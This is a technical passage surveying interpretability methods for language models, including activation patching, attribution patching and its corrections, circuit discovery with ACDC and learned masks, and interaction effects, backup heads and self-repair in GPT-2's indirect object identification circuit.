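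The clearest evidence for magnitude coding comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single memory vector. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat a sequence and found that some distinguished positions by scale. In a simplified version, token A is (1, 0), token B is (0, 1), and the network adds the first token at full size and the second at one tenth. It stores "A B" as (1, 0.1) and "B A" as (0.1, 1). Both positions use the same two directions, so no subspace holds the second token alone. To change "A B" into "A A", a researcher has to subtract 0.1 times B and add 0.1 times A, which gives (1.1, 0). This requires knowing each token's vector and each position's scale.

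It is less clear whether large transformers do this. They rescale the residual stream before each block, which removes its overall length but preserves the relative sizes of its parts. Mueller and colleagues consider non-linear mediators underexplored.

### Curved surfaces

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.2 1B represents a concept that varies continuously, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from the distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a curve. Probes trained to tell two neighbouring means apart worked only near those means on the curve, so no single direction represented the mean across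 the whole range.

They then tried to move activations from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Adding half the difference between the class averages for 300 and 700 shifted the predictions to 500 but made them much too spread out. Moving along a curve fitted through the class averages kept the spread close to 100.

Steering along a straight line could have worked here. The steering acted on the last layer, where logits are a linear function of the activation apart from a final rescaling. If the logits exactly followed the logarithm of a normal distribution, averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 would give a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same spread. The widening therefore reflects how this model stores its predictions.

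A valid patch on a curved surface has to account for what else the surface carries. Let g(μ, σ) be the fitted activation for mean μ and standard deviation σ. To change only the mean, a researcher could use

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h - g(\mu, \sigma) + g(\mu_{\text{source}}, \sigma)$$

This keeps both the standard deviation and whatever is specific to the prompt. Sarfati and colleagues found that separate curves for the mean and the standard deviation do not add up to the full surface, so g has to model both together. Swapping in a whole subspace from a real source prompt avoids fitting a surface, but it copies the source's standard deviation along with its mean.

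These results come only from lists of numbers. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) extends the approach to reasoning about cyclic and ordered concepts, and to a model that predicts video. Steering along the curve again gave more natural behaviour than steering in a straight line. When the researchers searched for interventions that produced natural behaviour, the activations they found traced a similar curve. This second result is especially useful because the search started from behaviour rather than from a surface fitted to activations, and a sufficiently flexible surface can fit almost any set of activations.

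### Anthropic's change of priorities

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders were central to a larger ambition to break a model into understandable parts and explain how they produce everything it does. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued this for years, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December that the team had shifted its focus to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Safety work also has more urgent needs, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and investigators want to know what a model was representing when it misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

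Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. It has already built monitors for its deployed models on some of these tools, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. One research tool of this kind is Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++ lens, an improved Jacobian lens. It groups a layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate translation to each, and combines the translations with weights that mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

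## Searching the candidates

A set of large autoencoders can produce hundreds of thousands of features, of which perhaps a hundred matter for the behaviour under study. Neurons and connections pose the same problem. The best way to search depends mainly on how many candidates there are and whether anyone can list them.

### What each method costs

Exhaustive search patches each candidate in turn and ranks them all by indirect effect. Mueller and colleagues compare it with other methods by the number of passes each needs through the network. In the table, ℓ is the number of layers, d the number of neurons in a layer's output, f the number of features an autoencoder learns per layer, and K the number of clusters. The entries leave out constant factors and training.

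| Method | Layers | Neurons | Sets of neurons | Directions and subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | ℓ | ℓd | 2^(ℓd) | impossible |
| Gradient estimates | constant | constant | not recommended | not applicable |
| Probing | ℓ | not applicable | ℓ | ℓ |
| Alignment search | ℓ | ℓd | ℓ | ℓ |
| Autoencoder features | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | ℓf, or constant with gradient estimates |
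| Clusters of similar units | K | K | K | K |

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 768 output neurons each, so an exhaustive search takes 12 patched runs for layers, 9,216 for single neurons and about 10²⁷⁷⁴ for sets of neurons. Testing each token position separately multiplies the first two figures by the number of tokens in the prompt. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts each neuron once per token position, which gives 2.7 billion for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

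The last column shows most clearly how the type of mediator limits the choice of method. Researchers have to learn directions before they can test them, and the training may take more computation than the search. According to Mueller and colleagues, training one autoencoder can take over a day on a single high-end processor, even for a model with under a billion parameters, and each layer needs its own autoencoder.

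### Top-k and greedy selection

Researchers often want a set of components, and there are two simple ways to avoid trying every set. Top-k selection patches each of the N candidates once and keeps the S with the largest effects, which takes N runs. Greedy selection, which Vig and colleagues used to find their ten heads, tests all the remaining candidates again after each addition:

$$N + (N-1) + \dots + (N-S+1) = NS - \frac{S(S-1)}{2}$$

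Greedily selecting 10 of 144 heads takes 1,395 runs for each pair of prompts, and selecting 400 of 9,216 neurons would take about 3.6 million. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly lower count for greedy selection because its formula starts at N − 1 rather than N, the number of candidates.

Neither method is guaranteed to find the best set, because components can duplicate or depend on one another. In Yan and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.2 1B, the joint effect of the top-k heads on a measure of gender bias fell from 0.450 to 0.366 as the set grew from 10% to 40% of all heads.

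### Attribution patching

Attribution patching avoids separate runs by estimating each effect from the slope of the output. Let m(h) be the output measure as a function of one component's activation h, with everything downstream recomputed. The clean activation is a and the counterfactual one is a′. If m is close to a straight line between them, then

$$m(a') \approx m(a) + \nabla m(a) \cdot (a' - a)$$

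Here ∇m(a) is the gradient, which holds the derivative of m with respect to each coordinate of the activation. Rearranging gives an estimate of the indirect effect measured by noising:

$$m(a) - m(a') \approx \nabla m(a) \cdot (a - a')$$

In the toy network Y = 2M + B, the gradient with respect to M is 2 and M changes by 3, so the estimate is 6. The estimate is exact because the network is linear.

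One forward pass on each prompt gives a and a′ for every component. One backward pass on the clean prompt gives every gradient, because backpropagation computes the derivatives with respect to all intermediate quantities together. Three passes therefore produce estimates for every head and neuron, however many there are.

The estimate can be badly wrong when the output levels off. Suppose the output is min(h, 1), which stops rising at h = 1, and the patch lowers h from 3 to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the gradient at h = 3 is 0, so the estimate is 0 × 3 = 0, and the component appears irrelevant. Using the gradient from the counterfactual run, where h = 0, gives 1 × 3 = 3, which is three times the true effect.

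Averaging the gradient along the way from 3 to 0 solves the problem. The gradient is 0 for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the last third, so its average is 1/3, and 1/3 × 3 = 1. This is the idea behind integrated gradients:

$$m(a) - m(a') = (a - a') \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla m\big(a' + t(a - a')\big)\, dt$$

The formula is exact, but in practice researchers average over a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points from 0.15 to 2.85, three lie below 1, so the average is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.9.

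Following this path separately for each component brings back the computation that attribution patching was meant to avoid. A faster variant moves all the components part of the way at once and computes their gradients together. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) does this for connections. In this variant, each gradient also reflects changes elsewhere in the network, so the average may not equal the component's own effect.

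### Two corrections in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues studied why attribution patching overlooks important components and proposed a corrected version, AtP\*. It addresses two causes.

The first is that attention weights level off. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can draw on. When one weight is close to 1, a small change to the query or key barely alters it, so the gradient is close to 0 even if the full patch would move attention to another word. AtP\* calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

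The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron adds 5.0 to the output along the residual stream, while its influence on later layers subtracts 4.8. The true effect is 0.2, but overestimating the subtracted part by 4% reduces the estimate to almost 0. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer that contributes to the cancellation produces a larger estimate, which makes the neuron detectable.

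In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with fewer passes than the alternatives, and AtP\* missed fewer of them. Kramár and colleagues compared only rankings, so these results do not show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are. They recommend patching the highest-ranked candidates exactly, which exposes false positives. They also patch random subsets of the remaining components to calculate an upper bound on the largest effect the ranking may have missed.

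### How closely the estimates match exact patching

Later studies directly compared the sizes of estimated and true effects. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Their correction, which can be applied once or in several steps, adds a second-order term to account for how the gradient changes along the patch.

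| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too expensive |

Both corrections work very well in some cases and poorly in others. In Pythia-410M, a single second-order step overshot and more than doubled the error. The output min(h, 1) shows another limit. It is flat around h = 3, so a single second-order step would still give 0, while five steps would give 0.6.

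Some of the remaining error may arise because the gradient calculation and the exact patch measured slightly different quantities. Integrated gradients for a single component should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but in Pythia-410M the error was about 18.5% with 35 points, slightly higher than with ten.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the response of the later network, not to the curve of the patched neuron's own activation function. Correcting for that curve alone made the estimates far worse. They did not test AtP\*, so the result does not show whether its exact treatment of attention would help. Normalisation, the rescaling before each block, was another suspected cause. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing it from GPT-2 small did not make attribution patching more accurate.

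The accuracy of the estimates also varies between models of the same kind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots from images and text. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and only 0.089 in π0.5. Kramár and colleagues had warned that estimates may be less reliable for whole layers, because patching a large part leaves more room for non-linear effects. Models have few enough layers that researchers can patch each one and measure its effect exactly.

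The errors often matter less than these figures suggest when the goal is to find the most important components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) studied layers of Gemma 2 9B with 14,336 hidden neurons each, and allowed 256 exact patches per layer. Using those patches on the neurons with the largest estimated effects was enough to find nearly all of the ten with the largest true effects.

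The paper's own method uses part of the budget to measure a representative sample, takes the median error in that sample, and adds it to every unmeasured estimate. This reduced the average error by 17% to 26% but hardly changed which neurons ranked highest. A version that carries corrections over from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for factual recall, but raised it by 52% in one model on the task with two names.

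### Learning which components to patch

A learned mask searches for a whole set at once. Each component gets a gate gᵢ between 0 and 1, which mixes its own activation with the counterfactual one:

$$h_{i,\text{patched}} = (1 - g_i)\,h_i + g_i\,h_i'$$

A gate of 0 leaves the component unchanged, and a gate of 1 patches it fully. Because the gates can take intermediate values, gradient descent can adjust all of them together while the network's weights stay fixed. Rounding each gate to 0 or 1 at the end gives the chosen set of components.

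Yan and colleagues use this approach to find at most S components with the largest joint effect E. Their method minimises

$$\frac{1}{1 + E} + \lambda_1 \sum_i g_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i g_i(1 - g_i)$$

The first term rewards a large effect and stays manageable when E is huge. The second penalises open gates, and the third penalises gates near 0.5, which would change a lot when rounded. If λ₁ is a fifth of λ₂, for example, the two penalties together push gates above 0.6 towards 1 and gates below 0.6 towards 0. All gates start at 0.5. The penalties grow during training, which stops once no more than S gates exceed 0.5. Desiderata-based component masking, an earlier method, lacks the third term, and Yan and colleagues found that it often left gates at intermediate values.

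They compared their method with greedy selection, top-k selection and the best of 1,000 random sets. These are the results for the 384 heads of GPT-2 medium on Winogender, where the effect is the proportional change in the bias ratio:

| Method | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best random set | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.2 |
| Top-k | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
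| Greedy | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.3 |
| Learned mask | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

The mask's results came close to those of greedy selection in less than a hundredth of the time. In GPT-2 small, which has fewer heads to test, top-k was faster than the mask.

The results for neurons need more caution. On the Professions data, the 5% of GPT-2 medium's neurons selected with the mask had a joint effect on the ratio of about 68 million, compared with 103 for top-k. Vig and colleagues had measured a total effect of only 116 for the same model and dataset. Even if a few extreme prompts inflate the average, a set that moves the output so much further than swapping the whole prompt does not describe how the model normally uses gender. Yan and colleagues found that about half of the components push the measure up and half push it down, so a search for the largest effect can patch only those that push it up.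 They mention that their method can instead look for the smallest set that reaches a target. Using the total effect as that target would fit the aims of mediation analysis better.

The type of mediator also affects the search. When Yan and colleagues put heads and neurons into one pool, the mask selected almost only neurons, which are far more numerous and have a stronger combined effect. The method selected a mixture only after they treated each layer's neurons as one unit. In LLaMA-13B, it then selected eight heads and two MLP blocks for a task with simple equations.

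### From components to connections

A list of important heads leaves open which of them pass information to which. Path patching tests a single connection, for example from head A to a later head B:

1. Run both prompts and store A's output from each.
2. Run the clean prompt again, but change what B reads from the residual stream by replacing A's clean output with its counterfactual one. All other components still read the clean value.
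3. Recompute B and everything that depends on it, and record the output.

Testing each connection takes one patched run. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections if we count the inputs to each head's queries, keys and values separately. Longer routes are far more numerous, with about 23 trillion (13¹²) even if we count only those that pass through at most one head per layer. Researchers therefore apply path patching by hand to routes they already suspect.

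In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for connections with ACDC, short for Automated Circuit Discovery. ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tests the incoming connections one at a time, replacing the value arriving along the connection with the counterfactual value and measuring the change in the output. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection for all later tests, so the result can depend on the order of testing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small on a task that requires completing a range of years with a later year. These included all five types of component that people had found by hand.

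ACDC needs up to one forward pass per connection, or up to about 32,000 for GPT-2 small. The number of connections grows at most with the square of the number of nodes, although *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes the compute ACDC needs as exponential in the number of nodes. The paper's alternative, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each connection, it multiplies the change in the value sent along it by the gradient at the receiving end. It then keeps the connections with the largest estimates.

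This works only if the output measure has a nonzero gradient on the clean run. ACDC's developers recommended the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean run's output. That divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, so every gradient, and therefore every estimate, is also zero. Syed and colleagues used measures such as the logit difference instead.

On two of three tasks, edge attribution patching was better than ACDC at recovering the circuits that people had found by hand. But its estimates of the connections' effects were poor. On one task, completing Python documentation in a small model, they explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects. A method can still choose well with inaccurate estimates, because it only needs to rank the connections roughly. Syed and colleagues suggest using edge attribution patching first and then running ACDC on the connections that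 remain.

Masks can also be learned for connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that one such method matched the faithfulness of ACDC's circuits in GPT-2 with fewer than half the connections and scaled to a model with 13 billion parameters.

### Narrowing the search in stages

A researcher can combine these methods by starting with large parts and moving to smaller ones. For GPT-2 small and a prompt of ten tokens, the search might go as follows:

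1. Patch the residual stream at each layer and position, which takes 120 runs, to see where the information is and when it moves.
2. Patch each of the 24 attention and MLP blocks and choose, say, the three most important of each.
3. Patch all 36 heads in the chosen attention blocks.
4. Estimate the effects of the hidden neurons in the chosen MLP blocks with three passes, then patch the 100 highest-ranked exactly.
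5. If the connections matter, estimate their effects among the remaining parts and run ACDC on the strongest.

The first four steps take 280 patched runs and three passes for the estimates. Patching every hidden neuron at every position would take 368,640.

Each stage can discard something important. If two heads in one block have effects of 2 and −2, the block's effect may be close to zero, so step 2 would drop it before anyone tested the heads. Patching a few of the discarded blocks head by head would help catch this. In step 4, a neuron whose influence has levelled off can have an estimate of zero and never reach the exact test, so it is worth also patching a random sample of low-ranked neurons. If a concept is spread over thousands of neurons, each may have only a small effect, and a search over directions would be more suitable.

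## When components depend on one another

Most of the search methods in the previous section score one component at a time while keeping the rest of the network in a fixed state. The score can change if that state changes, because later layers combine the component's output with their other inputs.

### Two networks with an interaction

In the toy network Y = 2M + B, patching the mediator M had the same effect in both directions. Suppose we add a product term, so that Y = 2M + B + MB. As before, M and B are both 0 on the counterfactual prompt, while M is 3 and B is 1 on the clean prompt.

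| Run | M | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual with clean M (denoising) | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Clean with counterfactual M (noising) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean | 3 | 1 | 10 |

Denoising M has an effect of 6 − 0 = 6, and noising M has an effect of 10 − 1 = 9. The difference, 3, is the interaction term. Changing only B has an effect of 1 when starting from the counterfactual run. The total effect is 10 = 6 + 1 + 3, where the 3 arises only when M and B change together.

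Now suppose Y = max(M, B), and both M and B go from 0 to 1. Noising M leaves Y at 1 because B is still 1, so the effect is 0. Denoising M raises Y from 0 to 1, so the effect is 1 and the interaction term is −1. The same holds for B. A search that used only noising would miss both components, although noising both at once takes Y from 1 to 0.

Replacing the maximum with the minimum reverses the problem. If Y = min(M, B), noising either component alone has an effect of 1 and denoising either alone has no effect, so a search that used only denoising would miss both.

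### The decomposition and its bound

The interaction term combines the outputs of all four runs:

$$\text{INT} = Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean}, M(\text{cf})) - Y(\text{cf}, M(\text{clean})) + Y(\text{cf})$$

Here "cf" stands for counterfactual. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this term, which comes from epidemiology, to relate the two directions of patching in a transformer:

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{pure indirect effect} + \text{INT}$$

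$$\text{total effect} = \text{pure indirect effect} + \text{pure direct effect} + \text{INT}$$

The pure direct effect is Y(clean, M(cf)) − Y(cf), which is 1 in the product network. Both equations hold for any network because the extra terms cancel.

Every component of a transformer has a bypass like B in the residual stream. Changing the prompt changes both the component and its bypass. Later layers apply nonlinear operations to the sum of the two, so the effect of one change can depend on the other.

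To bound the interaction, let Ψ be the output as a function of the residual stream just after the component has written to it. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the prompts and δ_B the change in its bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, if Ψ is smooth,

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\, \lVert\delta_B\rVert\, \max \lVert\nabla^2 \Psi\rVert$$

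The matrix of second derivatives, ∇²Ψ, describes how the slope of Ψ changes, and H̄ is its average over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. The noising and denoising effects both add up the slope along M's change, with the bypass at its clean value for noising and its counterfactual value for denoising. Subtracting one from the other leaves the change in slope as the bypass moves, which second derivatives measure.

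In the product network, the second derivative with respect to M and B is 1 everywhere, so the interaction is 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, which equals the bound. If the effects of the two changes add, as in Y = 2M + B, the interaction is zero however far apart the prompts are.

### Why similar prompts hide the problem

The bound multiplies the two changes, so the interaction tends to shrink faster than the effects as the prompts become more alike. If we halve both changes in the product network, the denoising effect falls from 6 to 3 and the interaction falls from 3 to 0.75, which takes the interaction from half the size of the denoising effect to a quarter.

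Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | singular or plural form of one word | 0.996 |
| Indirect object identification | names swapped | 0.919 |
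| Gender bias | one word exchanged | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | larger change | 0.513 |
| Indirect object identification | three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The correlation was even lower in larger models: 0.15 for GPT-2 medium with three unrelated names, and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on the task with years. The bound also helps explain why Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects nearly summed to the total effect on Winobias, where the prompts differed only in "she" and "he".

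Similar prompts make the two rankings agree, but they can also leave important heads out of both. With swapped names, noising ranks none of the four "induction" heads that help with indirect object identification in the top 26, but with three unrelated names, it ranks one of those heads second.

The problem is also absent from some test networks. Researchers often evaluate search methods on transformers compiled from short programs, because the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such networks. A method that does well on these networks may still fail on a trained model.

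### The circuit for indirect object identification

The best evidence on how components interact comes from a task where GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that the model prefers the correct name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They used path patching to work backwards from the output and proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads.

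| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is repeated |
| Induction | 4 | produce a similar signal using the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | 4 | carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
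| Name mover | 3 | attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction |
| Negative name mover | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | contribute to the answer when the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues found the last group by accident. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they ablated the three they had found all at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching with the name movers ablated and chose the eight other heads with the strongest direct influence on the output. Only four of these normally behave much like name movers.

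### What each direction misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head in both directions on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in each counterfactual. The table shows some of the results in logit difference, with each head's rank out of 144 in brackets.

| Head | Type | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
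| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 9.0 | backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

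Head 9.9, often written L9H9, has the largest effect under denoising, but most of that effect disappears under noising. Head 9.6 falls from second place under denoising to 142nd under noising, where its negative score means that patching it in the clean run slightly improves the answer. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising and between 15th and 128th under noising.

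The nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads detect the repeated name. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 does by denoising. This is because the counterfactual prompt has no repeated name and usually doesn't contain "Mary", so a signal that steers attention away from "John" has no correct name to steer it towards.

The denoising effect also varies widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation across prompts is larger than its average.

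### Effects of groups

Single scores cannot predict what happens when we patch several components together. For two components A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write

$$\text{effect of patching A and B} = \text{noising}(A) + \text{noising}(B) + \text{xINT}(A, B)$$

The last term, the cross-interaction, is positive if each component matters more once the other has been patched. In the network Y = max(M, B), both single effects are 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the cross-interaction is 1. A larger set has a separate term for every subset of two or more components, so 26 heads have about 67 million terms.

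Components that work in sequence tend to have negative cross-interactions. Patching head 8.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.21 and patching head 5.5 lowers it by 1.08, but patching both lowers it by about 1.79, less than the 2.30 sum of the separate effects. Head 8.6 depends partly on the signal from head 5.5, so patching both removes some of the same information twice.

In the task with years, by contrast, the MLP blocks in layers 1 and 2 partly replace each other. Ablating them separately lowers the output measure by 0.374 and 0.517, while ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the two separate drops combined. A chain alone, which is how earlier work mostly described the early MLP blocks, would give negative cross-interactions.

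The most surprising result was that ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 lost by ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit. The drop was also smaller in 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. But once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

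The group tests also cast doubt on the label "backup". If the backups replace the name movers, the backups' effects should grow when the name movers are ablated. The noising effect of head 10.2 grows from 0.05 to 0.31. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated. A negative interaction term therefore shows that a head's effect depends on the rest of the network, but not which other heads it depends on.

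### Redundant causes and self-repair

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example of overdetermination from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks when either throw is removed, so testing the throws one at a time finds no cause. The network Y = max(M, B) has the same structure.

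Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this overdetermination in large language models, where the effects of several causes of the same output usually add up. The MLP blocks in the task with years are a milder case. Each has a visible effect on its own, so testing them one at a time would detect them but underestimate their importance.

In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. We can build a network like this with M = x, B = x(1 − M) and Y = M + B, where x is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. On the clean prompt, M is 1, B is 0 and Y is 1. Noising M changes B to 1, so Y stays at 1. Denoising M changes Y from 0 to 1, but patching B alone has no effect in either direction, because B is 0 on both prompts. To find B's effect, we have to noise M first and then noise B as well, which changes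 Y from 1 to 0.

Dependence between components can also hide the early steps of a computation. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but does not survive because of the boulder. Likewise, one component can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, even though the first has no effect on the output.

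Mueller found such a gap in one of the feature circuits that Marks and colleagues built for Pythia-70M, where a layer 3 feature that helps continue numbered lists had no inputs. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the output measure, and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

When later components make up for an ablated one, researchers call it self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a model with 7 billion parameters. They ablated whole attention layers during factual recall and measured how much each layer's output adds directly to the answer's logit. In their examples, a later attention layer added more after the ablation, and later MLP blocks that normally subtract from the logit subtracted less. This happened even though the model had been trained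 without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the cause of the backup heads.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the search for self-repair to single heads and ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better after the ablation.

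Before producing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size, and this rescaling can offset part of an ablation's effect without any backup component. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10.5, and ablating it makes the stream 2% smaller. The remaining 10 becomes 10 / 0.98 ≈ 10.2, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. They also found neurons that normally oppose a head's contribution and do so less when the head is ablated. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

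### Finding backups by removing the primary components

If a backup is active only when another component fails, the obvious approach is to cause the failure and then search again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a scoring method. The researcher supplies a set S of primary components, and the method scores every other component u by

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \text{ ablated after } S) - E(u \text{ ablated alone})$$

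E measures how much ablating u changes the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the original model gives a high probability. In the preemption network, ablating B has no effect while M is intact but a large effect once M is removed, so B gets a high score. With GPT-2 small's three name movers as S, there are 141 candidates. Each requires two runs per prompt, plus two reference runs shared by all candidates, for a total of 284 runs per prompt.

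Gong and colleagues tested whether growth identifies the eight documented backups. They report the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 by chance.

| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Best score from the intact network | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth | 0.941 |
| Growth after removing other sets of three heads | 0.40 |

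The last row is an average over 16 sets of heads, chosen so that removing each set does about as much damage as removing the name movers. It shows that the method's results depend on which heads are missing, not only on the amount of damage. In another test, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers but held the eight highest-scoring heads at their original outputs, so that those eight could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when random heads were held instead.

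The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Growth was positively correlated with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 other tests, but the average correlation across the 12 was only 0.12. The method also requires the researcher to already know the primary components. The labels it recovers include the three heads that hardly changed in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' group test, so a high score against those labels does not prove that every head found is a true backup. The two papers used different ablations and output measures, which may explain part of the disagreement.

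### Holding possible backups still

Another solution is to stop later components from compensating while we test an earlier one. In the preemption network, we can hold B at its clean value of 0 while patching M. Y then falls from 1 to 0, which reveals M's effect. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) calls components held this way "witnesses".

Using witnesses reverses the ranking of the name movers and backup name movers in GPT-2 small. With ordinary noising, the backups have a joint effect of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. Averaging over different choices of witnesses gives 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

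Since nobody knows in advance which components to hold or patch together, the paper introduces a search method called JuntaLearner. It learns the probability of including each head in the patched set, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. The researchers compared it with exact noising of one head at a time on five tasks in three models, using scores that give extra weight to small circuits.

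| Method | Task performance lost when the circuit is patched | The same, minus damage to other tasks | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Exact noising, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

With one setting per model, the improvement is tiny. The first row shows a larger improvement, but it uses the best-scoring settings for each case. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is speed on the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, where training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact noising. JuntaLearner was slower on the two smaller models.

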